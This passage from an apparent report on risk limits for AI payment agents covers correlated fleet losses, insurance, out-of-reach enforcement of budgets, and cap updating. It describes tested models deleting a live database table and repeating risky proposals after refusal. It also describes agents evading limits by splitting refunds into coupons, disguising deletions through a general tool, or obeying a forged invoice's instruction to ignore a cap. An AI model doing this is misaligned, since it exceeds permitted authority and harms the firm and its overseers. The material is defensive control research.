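The firm could also use the formula to check its more detailed estimate. It might let a department use the department's own data to justify a cap of up to three times the formula's figure, and require the finance department to repeat the error count before allowing a higher cap. This rule would permit the invoice agent's $3,000 cap, but not an increase to $5,300 without the repeat count.

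## Setting a total for many agents that share a model

How much a firm could lose with ten invoice agents depends on whether their errors are related, as well as on the cap for each agent. If the errors are unrelated, a bad year for one agent will usually be an ordinary year for the rest, so the combined limit can be smaller than the sum of ten separate limits. If the agents share a model, one fault can cause large losses from all ten in the same year.

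### Ten invoice agents

Suppose a group has ten subsidiaries, each the size of the firm in the example and with its own copy of the invoice agent. Every agent makes 75 errors a year on average and has a $15,000 cap. The firm in the example starts with a $3,000 cap because its error rate is uncertain. This case uses $15,000 because that cap uses up the whole $250,000 limit when the rate is 75, so the effect of adding agents is easy to see.

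| Assumption | Average annual loss | One-in-20-year loss | One-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents fail independently | $1.34 million | $1.51 million | $1.68 million |
| Their worst years coincide | $1.34 million | $1.92 million | $2.5 million |
| Independent errors, plus a possible faulty update | $1.38 million | $1.54 million | $3.7 million |

When agents' losses are independent, pooling their limits reduces only the margin above the average loss. Each agent loses about $134,000 in an average year, so ten lose $1.34 million with either separate or pooled limits. The margin falls from about $1.2 million for ten separate limits to $340,000 for a pooled one.

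The last row adds an invented 2% chance each year that a faulty update makes every agent get 3% of its payments wrong, 20 times the usual rate, for a month before anyone notices. The update would cause about 1,190 extra errors, costing $2.1 million. It adds only $42,000 to the average annual loss and is too rare to change the one-in-20-year loss much. But it raises the one-in-1,000-year loss well above $2.5 million, the sum of the ten limits, because those limits were calculated without it. With the update included, each agent's own figure would be about $435,000.

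Any mistake in the group's estimate of the error rate also affects all ten agents. If the true rate were 194 errors a year, the pilot's upper bound, the ten agents would lose about $3.5 million in an average year, even without a faulty update. But the group would discover the mistake sooner, because ten agents produce evidence ten times as fast as one.

### What the agents share

| Shared part | A fault that reaches every agent | A way to separate the agents |
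|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | An update that misreads decimal points | Run some agents on another model |
| Prompt template | An edit that drops the check for duplicate invoices | Release edits to a few agents first |
| Tool catalogue | A compromised payment tool | Fix the tool versions for each group of agents |
| Credential scheme | A template that lets every agent edit supplier records | Issue separate, narrower credentials |

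Checking each agent separately can miss these faults. Hsu and colleagues point out that on an internal platform, one compromised tool or overly permissive credential template would affect all the agents together, yet no agent's individual profile would show it. They propose an additional profile for the platform itself that limits what any agent built there can do. A breach of that limit would void the profiles of all the agents that rely on it.

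Shared credentials also let a compromise spread from one agent to the next. Nagaraj and Lee apply a threshold from epidemiology, under which an outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If each compromises two on average, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of a big fleet. Dividing the fleet into eight groups with separate credentials would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 10% of the fleet, though an attacker could start in several groups at once. Agents that can message each other need the same separation, because a compromised agent may persuade another to act.

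### Why adding agents does not dilute a shared fault

Xu and colleagues give a short formula for this, written for an insurer with many customers. Each customer's loss is ordinary most of the time, but with probability q a shared failure hits everyone. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)².

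The formula does not include the number of customers. For the invoice agents, q is 2%, and the faulty update raises an agent's average annual loss from $134,000 to $345,000, so the shared part has a standard deviation of about $29,600 per agent. The standard deviation from ordinary errors is about $33,000 for one agent, but falls to $10,500 per agent with ten agents and $3,300 with a hundred.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for the worst years. Let p be the chance of a shared shock, M the loss it adds to each agent, μ the average ordinary loss and τ the confidence level. As the fleet grows, expected shortfall per agent approaches

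M × p / (1 − τ) + μ,

while expected loss is only M × p + μ. With p at 3%, τ at 95%, M at 1 and μ at 0.15, the floor is 0.75 and the expected loss is 0.18. Their simulation of up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752.

The formula applies only when p is no larger than 1 − τ, here 0.1%. The invoice agents' update is much more likely than that, so the worst 0.1% of years all include it and M counts in full. The floor is therefore about $345,000 per agent, or $3.45 million for ten.

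Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are illustrative, and they describe calibration as largely unsolved because a firm may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none. They recommend assuming values and testing how much the answer changes. For the invoice agents, the probability of such a failure has little effect on the one-in-1,000-year loss as long as it is clearly above 0.1%. Lowering the probability from 2% to 0.5% reduces the loss only from $3.7 million to $3.6 million. Finding the fault after a week instead of a month reduces it to about $2.1 million, so the group should focus on estimating and shortening that delay.

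Using different models would not remove every link between agents. If each agent passes on 60% of the average harm among its peers, Nagaraj and Lee's floor rises to 2.5 times its original level. They also show that agents with nothing in common can fail together if they copy each other more under stress. They call this a conjecture because no experiment has tested whether agents behave this way. The effect matters less for invoice agents in separate subsidiaries than for agents that pass work to each other.

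### How banks handled dependence

Banks faced the same question with their categories of operational loss. By default, Basel II required them to add up the capital for each category, as if every category would have its worst year at the same time. A bank could hold less if it satisfied its supervisor that it had soundly modelled the dependence between categories.

In the Basel Committee's 2008 data collection, 43% of banks using the AMA modeled dependence between losses with copulas, formulas that join separate loss distributions into one. Another 17% used correlation coefficients, and 31% used other methods. The Committee's 2011 guidelines still treated dependence as an evolving area in which the choice of method could change a bank's capital. ORX's *Banking and insurance correlation reports* (2022) were meant to let members compare their correlation estimates with other firms'.

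Banks had too little data to settle how strongly losses in different categories are correlated. With ten annual totals for each of two categories, a measured correlation must exceed about 0.63 before a standard test can distinguish it from zero. The most popular copula, the Gaussian, also implies that extreme losses rarely coincide. At a correlation of 0.5, if one category has a one-in-1,000-year loss, the chance that a second does too in the same year is only about 5%. The Gaussian copula is therefore a poor model of ten agents running the same faulty update, because they can all fail together.

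A firm can look up which of its agents share a model or a credential scheme. It can then simulate the failure of that shared part directly, as in the table above, so it doesn't need to infer a correlation from past losses.

### Dividing the total

Suppose the group's board accepts a one-in-1,000-year loss of $2.5 million from the ten agents together. Nagaraj and Lee's rule counts the shared failure in full against that total and pools only the independent losses. With a cap of $5,000 on each payment, the faulty update would cost about $1.42 million and the pooled ordinary errors would require $1.08 million, which together use up the $2.5 million.

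Allowing for the update therefore cuts each agent's cap from $15,000 to $5,000. The lower cap costs the group little, because reviewing payments above $5,300 already saves money at the best estimate of the error rate.

Each agent then gets a sub-limit of about $150,000, its own one-in-1,000-year loss from ordinary errors. The sub-limits add up to $1.5 million, more than the $1.08 million available, because independent agents almost never have their worst years together, so someone must watch the combined total as well as the sub-limits. If the agents differed in size, the group could divide the $1.08 million in proportion to each agent's average loss in simulated years when the total is close to its limit.

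The group's chief risk officer should hold the other $1.42 million centrally as a reserve for shared failures. If the group divided it among the subsidiaries, each could use its portion to justify a higher cap, and a faulty update would then cost more than the group had allowed for.

Splitting the agents between two models reduces the reserve they need. If five agents ran on each model and the models' faults were unrelated, the one-in-1,000-year loss would fall from about $2.5 million to $1.8 million. Faulty updates would be twice as frequent, but each would affect half as many agents. The group would also have to test two systems and would collect evidence on each half as fast. If both models ran in the same surrounding software, they could still send the same payment twice.

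Releasing updates in stages is cheaper. If the group gave each update to two agents first and found the fault within a week, the loss would be about $70,000 instead of $1.4 million. But this works only for changes the group controls. If the provider altered its model without notice, the change would reach all ten agents at once.

### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

The group bears any losses above the total unless someone else has agreed to bear them. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often exclude liability for consequential damage in their contracts.

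*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules for jobs that a customer gives to an outside agent. A third party holds the customer's fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. Holding the fee this way is enough for work such as writing a report, but it does not protect any other money the customer must hand over before the agent can start. For jobs that require such money, an underwriter can offer cover for a premium and require the agent's provider to post collateral.

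In their example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the job fails in a way the contract covers, the collateral goes toward the loss and the underwriter pays the rest, up to a limit. If the customer declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job stops unless a person explicitly accepts the full risk.

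Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter charged

premium = chance of failure × (amount at stake − collateral) × (1 + loading),

where the loading is a margin for costs, capital and profit. With no loading and perfect knowledge of each job's risk, customers chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61%. Doubling the premium, a loading of 1, cut those figures to 12.6% and 24%. The demand for collateral also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which reduced failures by between 12% and 23%.

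With no loading, the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that a loading is necessary. They are right that it is, but this debt is weak evidence. By their own formula, an underwriter with perfect knowledge and no loading breaks even on average, so the debt reflects bad luck in a single run. The underwriter lost far more, $67,483, when it mistook every dangerous job for a safe one and customers bought more of the underpriced cover.

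A more serious limitation is that the simulation draws each job independently, so it never includes a faulty model that makes thousands of covered jobs fail together. An underwriter that looked solvent in this test could become insolvent the first time that happened. Xu and colleagues also find that accurate pricing alone does not keep an insurer solvent. In their simulation, a heavy charge for extreme losses raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. They conclude that covering shared failures still requires policy limits, reinsurance or a public backstop.

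The standard would suit a firm that hires an outside payment agent. The invoice group runs its own agents, so it has no separate provider to post collateral and would have to buy ordinary insurance.

### What insurers cover now

Until recently, many business policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how this is ending. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, including one that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that American regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, writes that exclusions are also spreading through errors-and-omissions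 policies, which cover professional mistakes.

The general liability exclusion makes little difference to the invoice group, because general liability policies pay for harm to other people, and a misdirected payment is the group's own loss. The exclusion matters more for an agent that advises customers or writes to them.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing terms apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. But cyber policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, before they cover a loss. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to repair weaknesses, but that exploits one and exposes data. Because the agent had permission to be there, the policy may not cover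 the loss. The same problem arises when an invoice agent uses its own valid login to pay the wrong supplier.

Firms can buy specialist cover for AI risk, but few seem to have done so. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and several startups as sellers of standalone AI liability policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk.

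Insurers have trouble pricing these policies for the same reasons that firms have trouble setting limits. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* attributes the trouble to sparse records of what agents did and behaviour that varies from run to run. The invoice group can give insurers better evidence than most applicants can, because it logs every payment and has counted the errors.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls reliance on a few foundation models the clearest new limit on what private insurers can cover, because one failure can produce claims at many insurers at once. Claims Journal reports that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for such an event.

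The group should therefore ask how far each shared fault could spread beyond its own agents. A bad edit to its prompt template affects only its ten agents, and an insurer can spread that loss over many other customers. But a faulty update from the model's provider could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. Unless a policy explicitly covers faulty provider updates, the group should keep its full $1.42 million reserve.

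## Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

The invoice agent has a $3,000 cap on each payment, but its bank login permits transfers of up to $2 million a day. If the agent holds that login and the cap is only a sentence in its instructions, nothing stops a $30,000 payment when the agent misreads an amount or follows an instruction in a forged invoice to ignore the cap. Software that the agent cannot change has to check each payment against the cap before it reaches the bank.

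### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

In Chen's design, the model has no passwords for the database, the refund system or the payment service. It can only propose actions, which a separate program then carries out or rejects. Even if the model makes a mistake or is deceived, it cannot make a payment on its own.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* likewise treats any party that communicates through a language model as a potential attacker. All checking must be done by deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. The screen on which a user approves a purchase must also work without a language model, because otherwise an agent could describe one purchase and submit another.

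For the invoice firm, this means a payment service holds the bank login and the agent sends it proposals. The service takes the supplier's account number from the firm's own records, even if the agent's message contains a different one. The limits and the running total are in a database that the agent can't write to. If the agent can also write code, it must not be able to install that code on the payment service.

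The limit covers only payments that go through the service, so payments made through a forgotten second login would bypass it. Chen says the scheme offers no defence against stolen passwords or a compromised payment program. The firm still needs ordinary security against both.

### Price, reserve, then act

Chen's program handles each proposed action in three steps:

1. **Quote.** The program puts the request into a standard form, checks it against current records, looks up the safe default and prices the action. The price is an estimate of how much riskier the action is than its safe default, plus a margin for error. Nothing outside the program has changed yet.
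2. **Bind.** If the price fits within the amount left in a shared ledger, the program reserves that amount and issues a permit for this action alone. If it doesn't fit, the program carries out the safe default or passes the request to a person.
3. **Commit.** The software that performs the action checks the permit against the action, the ledger and the current records. If any of these no longer match, the permit is void, and the program must price the action again or use the safe default.

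Suppose two copies of the invoice agent share a cumulative cap with $5,000 left, and each proposes a $3,000 payment at the same moment. If each copy looked up the balance and then paid, both payments would go out. A ledger that checks and deducts in one operation lets one payment through and leaves $2,000, so the other becomes a draft. The commit step guards against records that change after the quote. If a clerk pays an invoice by hand just after the quote, the agent's permit no longer matches the record.

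The ledger deducts an action's price regardless of the loss the action actually causes, and it refunds nothing when the action goes well. An agent that never makes a mistake will therefore still run out of budget. Chen accepts this in exchange for a cautious guarantee and leaves refunds to later work.

When the program cannot interpret a request, it lists up to five plausible readings and records the price of the most expensive one. Without this rule, a model that often garbled its requests would look safer than one that wrote them clearly.

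### What the budget guarantees

In *Foundations*, Chen proves a guarantee about the total risk the agent can take. Let Bₜ be the budget left at step t and c̄ₜ the price of the proposed action. The program executes the action only if

c̄ₜ ≤ Bₜ, and then sets Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − c̄ₜ.

The prices of all executed actions therefore cannot add up to more than the starting budget, B₀. If every price is at least as high as the action's true extra risk, the total extra risk cannot exceed B₀. Chen assumes that all the prices are high enough with probability 1 − δ, so the guarantee holds with that probability. The proof is a few lines of subtraction, and the difficulty is in estimating losses well enough to justify the assumption.

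*Insuring Every Action* also gives a bound on actual losses. If each action s has at most a probability αₛ of costing more than its price, the chance that total losses ever exceed total prices is at most the sum of the αₛ. Applied directly to the invoice agent, this bound would be useless because the reserve would have to equal the $75 million the agent pays in a year. For 95% confidence over 50,000 payments, each payment could have only a one-in-a-million chance of costing more than its price. The agent gets about one payment in 667 wrong, so every price would have to cover the full payment.

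Chen avoids this by charging nothing for payments below the monetary cap, so the guarantee doesn't cover the agent's ordinary errors, which the cumulative cap has to limit. The guarantee is useful for a small number of large or irreversible actions.

Chen sets the margin for error in the prices with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound new ones. The basic method assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and an agent that changes its requests after a refusal breaks that assumption. Chen recommends an adaptive version for this situation, but has not yet checked on fresh data whether the prices are high enough as often as the guarantee requires.

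### How much reserve the agents needed

Chen's authority frontier shows how much authority the program released at each budget in the four test environments. Authority here means the share of the agent's priced actions that the program carried out, weighted in most of the tests by how serious each action was.

| Environment | Evidence | Reserve needed to release half the authority |
|---|---|---|
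| Customer refunds | 5 simulated cases | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 published agent records | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 published agent records | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs by three models | 6,457 |

The 22-fold spread mentioned earlier is between the top and bottom rows. One passage in the paper puts the database figure above the largest budget tested, but the same passage reports that 55% of authority was released at that budget, so 6,457 is the more plausible figure.

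The database results also show how abruptly losses can rise.

| Reserve | Average loss per run | Runs in which the agent deleted a table |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Deleting a table requires a reserve of about 6,400. Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, therefore let the agents delete tables and quadrupled the average loss. With no limit, the agents lost about $1,075 per run, so the larger budget gave little protection. Similarly, for airline bookings, raising the budget from 500 to 750 increased the measured loss from 25 to 356 because the agent could then book flights.

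A firm that plans to raise a budget should therefore first list the actions that the increase would allow. It should separately forbid any that it never wants the agent to take, as the invoice firm did with deletions.

In the refund test, Chen also compared the budget with a fixed cap on each action. The fixed cap released 75% of authority, and the average loss was $287, only slightly less than the $302 with no limit. A budget of 700 released 77% of authority and roughly halved the loss, to $147. The simulation also counted wrongly refused refunds as losses, so a program couldn't do well by refusing everything. The test used five invented cases, too few to establish the size of the advantage, but the result is consistent with the general weakness of a per-action cap used alone.

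### Three models under the same limit

Chen then let three models work on a live database: OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. One task encouraged them to delete a table that was still in use, and the other to delete rows wrongly marked as out of date. Each model did each task five times under each of five settings, for 150 runs in total.

With a budget of 500, the program prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs ($1,350 in each table run and $700 in each row run). This was almost certain in advance, because either deletion would have exceeded the budget. The result confirms that the software works but provides little information about the models.

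A budget of 6,500 was enough to allow table deletion. Both OpenAI models then deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in only two, so its average loss was lower, at $540. At the low budget, the models kept trying after a refusal, making an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further risky proposals. Of the three, gpt-5.4-mini was the most persistent on the table task and the least on the row task.

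Five runs are too few to rank the models, and two tasks are too few to predict how they would behave elsewhere. When setting a limit, it is safer to assume that an agent will use all the authority it has, as two of the three models did here.

### Ten coupons and one refund

An agent can also get past a limit by repeatedly making smaller requests. Chen tested a customer-service agent that had a budget of 500 and could issue coupons of up to $50 each without using any of it. The program refused a single $500 refund, which counted as 675 against the budget, but issued ten $50 coupons, which counted as zero.

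The repair is to base the charge on the running total, as described earlier. If E is the number of dollars a customer has received in the period, the combined price is

Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0).

The first coupon still uses none of the budget, and each later one uses 75. Ten coupons would therefore use 675, the same as the refund. But if the program deducted each coupon's amount separately, it would still issue seven, worth $350, before the budget ran out. Chen adds a rule that the program must calculate the total for the whole set before issuing any coupons, so it refuses all ten.

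That rule works only if the program knows that more coupons are coming. An agent that asked for one coupon a day could still collect seven. The running total limits the damage in this case if the period is long enough and the agent can't start a new total by opening a second customer account.

An agent can also disguise an action without splitting it. In another test, the agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The program classed the command as an ordinary outside message, assigned it a value of 230 instead of 1,000, and let it run. Chen fixed this by making the program check the command's contents before assigning a value. The fix covers only the database commands in the test, so a firm is safer if it gives the agent no general-purpose tool.

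### Deriving a daily limit

A cumulative cap also has to allow for the time it takes people to notice a fault. Suppose the invoice firm will accept a loss of $100,000 from one runaway, such as a faulty update that misdirects every payment, and that staff take two days to notice. If the agent can spend at most D dollars a day and the fault lasts T days, the loss is at most D × T. The daily limit is therefore

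D = $100,000 / 2 = $50,000.

But the agent pays $300,000 on an average day. Under this limit it would do a sixth of its work, and people would have to approve the rest. To let it work at full volume, the firm would have to notice a fault within

T = $100,000 / $300,000 = one-third of a day,

or 2 hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour working day. If volume tripled at month-end, it would have 53 minutes.

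The $3,000 cap makes this easier, because people already approve every larger payment. If invoice sizes follow the distribution assumed earlier, those of up to $3,000 account for 88% of invoices but only about 48% of the money, or $143,000 a day. The firm could limit payments made without human approval to $180,000 a day, which leaves room for busier days outside month-end. It would then have almost four and a half hours to notice a fault.

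This calculation assumes the agent spreads its payments evenly over the day, but a runaway agent could send the whole $180,000 in a few minutes. The firm therefore also needs an hourly limit of $22,500. In busy hours, some payments would wait until the next hour.

A daily limit should apply to a rolling 24-hour period. If a $50,000 limit resets at midnight instead, a fault lasting from noon on Monday to noon on Wednesday could use three days' allowances, or $150,000. A rolling limit would keep the loss to $100,000.

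The $100,000 also has to fit within the firm's annual limit of $250,000. At the pilot's error rate, ordinary errors under a $3,000 cap take up about $115,000 of that limit, which leaves enough room. At the upper bound of the pilot's error rate, they take up all of it. Until the firm has checked more payments, it would need a lower cap or a larger risk appetite to allow for a runaway as well.

Detecting errors faster usually costs less than lowering the limit. A simple program can compare the payments sent each hour with the approved invoices and the bank accounts on file, and stop the agent if a payment doesn't match. It would miss a forged invoice that someone had already approved, because the payment would match the records.

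### Two failures of trading limits

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a limit that was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). In July 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that split customers' orders into smaller ones. A counter had originally stopped this function once the customer's order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. On August 1, the server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

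Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales, so at their average rate of growth they would have passed the limit within a second. No automatic control enforced the limit, and staff relied on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

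Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty program, but did not compare the orders the program sent out with those it had received. Knight's counter, in effect a cumulative cap, was inside the program it was supposed to limit, and a routine change to that program disabled it. The invoice firm needs to compare the agent's outputs with its inputs as the last step before the bank, in software separate from the agent's.

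At Citigroup, some limits worked and others did not. On May 2, 2022, a trader at its London-based broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the dollar field, creating a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traces what happened next.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares per stock, which the trader could not override | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
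| Limit of $100 million on the whole basket, which the trader could override | Produced a warning that the trader overrode |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Staff watching for unusual orders | Did not escalate 284 alerts |

The trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, at a loss of $48 million. The loss could have been much larger, but the trading software was spreading the sales over the whole day, which worked like a rate limit.

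The main gap was that London had no compulsory limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concludes that the same control in London would have prevented the incident. The $2 billion limit per stock was also far too high, at 34 times the value of the entire intended trade. Citigroup later cut it to $250 million.

Missing data weakened two other safeguards. The field the trader used to check the basket's value showed 58 million because a price feed had failed, and the warning about the basket's total listed the value as unavailable. Software that cannot calculate a total should refuse the order. The invoice firm's payment service should likewise stop paying if it loses contact with its ledger, instead of assuming that some budget remains.

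The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The invoice firm can test all its systems together by submitting a $30,000 payment to an account it owns and confirming that the payment stops. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trade.

### When people approve the mistake

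Asking a person to approve an action achieves little if the screen makes approval the easiest response. The Citigroup trader saw a window with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling, and could dismiss all the optional ones with one click.

Adding approvers doesn't necessarily catch mistakes. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead, it sent them nearly $1 billion of its own money, the whole balance of the loan. The trial court found that three people had handled the payment under the bank's approval procedure. All three believed that one setting would keep the principal inside the bank, but the software required three settings.

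If three people each caught 80% of errors independently, together they would miss less than 1%. But Citibank's staff shared the same misunderstanding, so the extra approvals added no protection. Software that compared the amount leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due would have been a better safeguard.

Getting the money back took more than two years. Some lenders returned their share, but a judge ruled in 2021 that the others could keep theirs. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022 and held that the lenders had to return about $500 million, according to Herrick's *Revlon Lenders Must Return $500 Million Mistaken Wire Transfer to Citibank*. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, lists settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022.

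The invoice firm's approvers should therefore see the original invoice and the supplier's usual amounts, taken from the firm's records rather than the agent's summary. They should decide on one payment at a time. If a payment needs a second approver, that person should check something different, such as whether the goods arrived.

### Limits in agent payment systems

Some payment systems for agents now include limits of this kind, such as AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. When a user will not be present for a purchase, the user signs limits in advance, and the agent signs each purchase with its own key. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the purchase against the limits before releasing those details. The seller separately checks that the basket is one the user allowed.

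A total budget is harder to enforce than a limit on a single purchase, because someone must keep a record of earlier purchases as well as check the signed documents. To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an authorisation unless the seller or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, although AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. FARIGATE, a vendor of software that checks AP2 payments, says that its product records a user's total budget but does not yet enforce it. A signed budget could therefore serve as evidence in a dispute even though it did not stop the payment that exceeded it.

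AP2 also has little practical record. Lumar (2026), a company that assesses how ready websites are for agents, found early pilots in July but no verified use by outside companies in live commerce.

Dakota, a payment operator, limits the amount and number of payments over a set period. It can apply these limits to each payee and to all the agent's payments combined. Its software also reports how much of each limit remains, so a firm can see before a payment is due that a limit will block it.

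If a customer changes whom the agent may pay, Dakota still counts earlier payments toward the overall limit. Suppose an agent has spent $20,000 of a $25,000 monthly budget when a manager adds a supplier. If the change reset the total, the agent could spend another $25,000, bringing that month's spending to $45,000.

The invoice firm pays its suppliers by bank transfer, while AP2's first version was built mainly for cards, so the firm needs its own payment service. It can also draw the payments the agent makes without approval from a separate bank account with no overdraft, which the finance department tops up to $180,000 each morning. Even if the payment service and every other check failed, the agent could not spend more than the account held.

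## Raising, lowering and suspending the budget

The invoice agent starts with a $3,000 cap because its pilot was short. As the agent pays more invoices, the firm learns more about its error rate and can recalculate the cap. The firm also has to decide in advance what would lower the cap and what would stop the agent from paying at all.

### Updating the error rate

Statisticians commonly revise an error rate with the gamma-Poisson update. The firm describes its beliefs about the rate r with a gamma distribution, a curve whose height at r is proportional to

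r^(a − 1) × e^(−br),

where a and b keep track of the errors and payments seen so far. If the next n payments contain k independent errors, the firm adds k to a and n to b. A firm with no opinion at the start can use a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely and sets a to 1 and b to 0.

After the pilot, a is 4 and b is 2,000. The 95% upper bound is still 194 errors a year, because the two methods always agree when the prior is flat. If the next 10,000 payments contain five errors, a rises to 9, b rises to 12,000 and the upper bound falls to 60. The largest cap that keeps the one-in-1,000-year loss within $250,000 then rises from $3,000 to about $21,000. The table shows the results for other error counts.

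| Errors in the next 10,000 payments | Best estimate for a year | Upper bound | Largest cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 60 | $21,000 |
| 15 | 75 | 111 | $7,500 |
| 30 | 138 | 184 | $3,300 |
| 45 | 200 | 254 | $2,000 |

Thirty errors would mean the agent's error rate was almost twice what the pilot suggested. The cap would still rise slightly, because the $3,000 cap already allowed for 194 errors a year.

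Even with five errors, the firm should set the cap at about $12,000, not $21,000. A more accurate agent makes each review less valuable, but this raises the break-even payment only from $5,300 to about $12,000. With a $12,000 cap, the agent would pay about $257,000 without approval on an average day, so the firm would also have to revisit the $180,000 daily limit. Raising that limit to $320,000 would leave the firm two and a half hours to notice a runaway before it cost $100,000, compared with almost four and a half now.

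The 10,000 payments count as evidence only if the firm knows which were wrong. People already review about 1,200 of them under the $3,000 cap, and checking the rest at $8 each would cost about $70,000. A $12,000 cap would save roughly $43,000 a year in reviews but add about $19,000 in losses, so the checking would take about three years to pay for itself. The firm should look for cheaper evidence, such as rerunning old invoices or matching payments against suppliers' monthly statements.

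A fall in the number of errors can also mean that reviewers have stopped looking carefully. Five errors in 10,000 payments is a third of the pilot's rate, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in seven. If the reviewers caught only 80% of errors, the upper bound would be 75 instead of 60, and the largest cap would be about $14,600.

The firm should set in advance the dates on which it can raise the cap, perhaps once a quarter. If it recalculated the bound after every payment and raised the cap as soon as the bound allowed, it would tend to raise it just after a lucky run. It can lower the cap at any time.

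### Setting an alarm

The update reacts slowly when an agent gets worse, because it gives last year's payments the same weight as last week's. Suppose the agent has made 18 errors in 12,000 payments and its error rate then doubles. A month later, the best estimate would rise only from 75 errors a year to about 94. The firm therefore needs an alarm based on recent errors alone.

At 75 errors a year, the firm expects about six a month. It would see 14 or more by chance in about one month in 200. A lower alarm level detects a real change sooner but causes more false alarms.

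| Errors in a month that set off the alarm | False alarms at 75 errors a year | Average time to catch a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | one month in 19 | 1.4 months |
| 14 | one month in 195 | 2.7 months |
| 17 | one month in 3,600 | 7.7 months |

With a $5,300 cap, a doubled error rate costs the firm about $7,700 a month, so setting the alarm at 11 instead of 14 saves roughly $10,000 each time the rate doubles. If the firm responded to every alarm by checking all payments for a month, a false alarm would cost about $32,000, and the lower level would pay for itself only if the error rate doubled about twice a year. But if someone first spends an afternoon reading the month's errors, a false alarm costs very little and 11 is the better level.

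A running total does a little better than a single month's count. Each month the firm adds the number of errors and subtracts nine, never letting the total fall below zero, and the alarm goes off at five. This gives one false alarm about every ten years and catches a doubling in errors in about two months. None of these alarms is fast enough for a faulty update that misdirects every payment, so the firm relies on the hourly check to catch that.

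The alarm level has to change with the estimate. If the agent makes 33 errors a year, the firm should set the alarm at nine a month. With the old level of 14, an agent whose errors tripled would set off the alarm only about one month in 22.

### Why checking continues after the cap rises

Raising the cap from $3,000 to $12,000 cuts the number of reviews from about 6,000 a year to about 530. The firm then stops reviewing most of the larger payments just as it starts to bear the losses from mistakes in them. The alarm also counts only the errors that someone finds. If the firm found half of the agent's errors, the agent would have to make about 28 in a month before the alarm, set at 14, went off.

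A random sample of 1,000 payments a year would contain one or two errors at the pilot's error rate, too few to replace those reviews. The firm should still sample payments, mostly those it has just stopped reviewing, and combine the results with the supplier statements.

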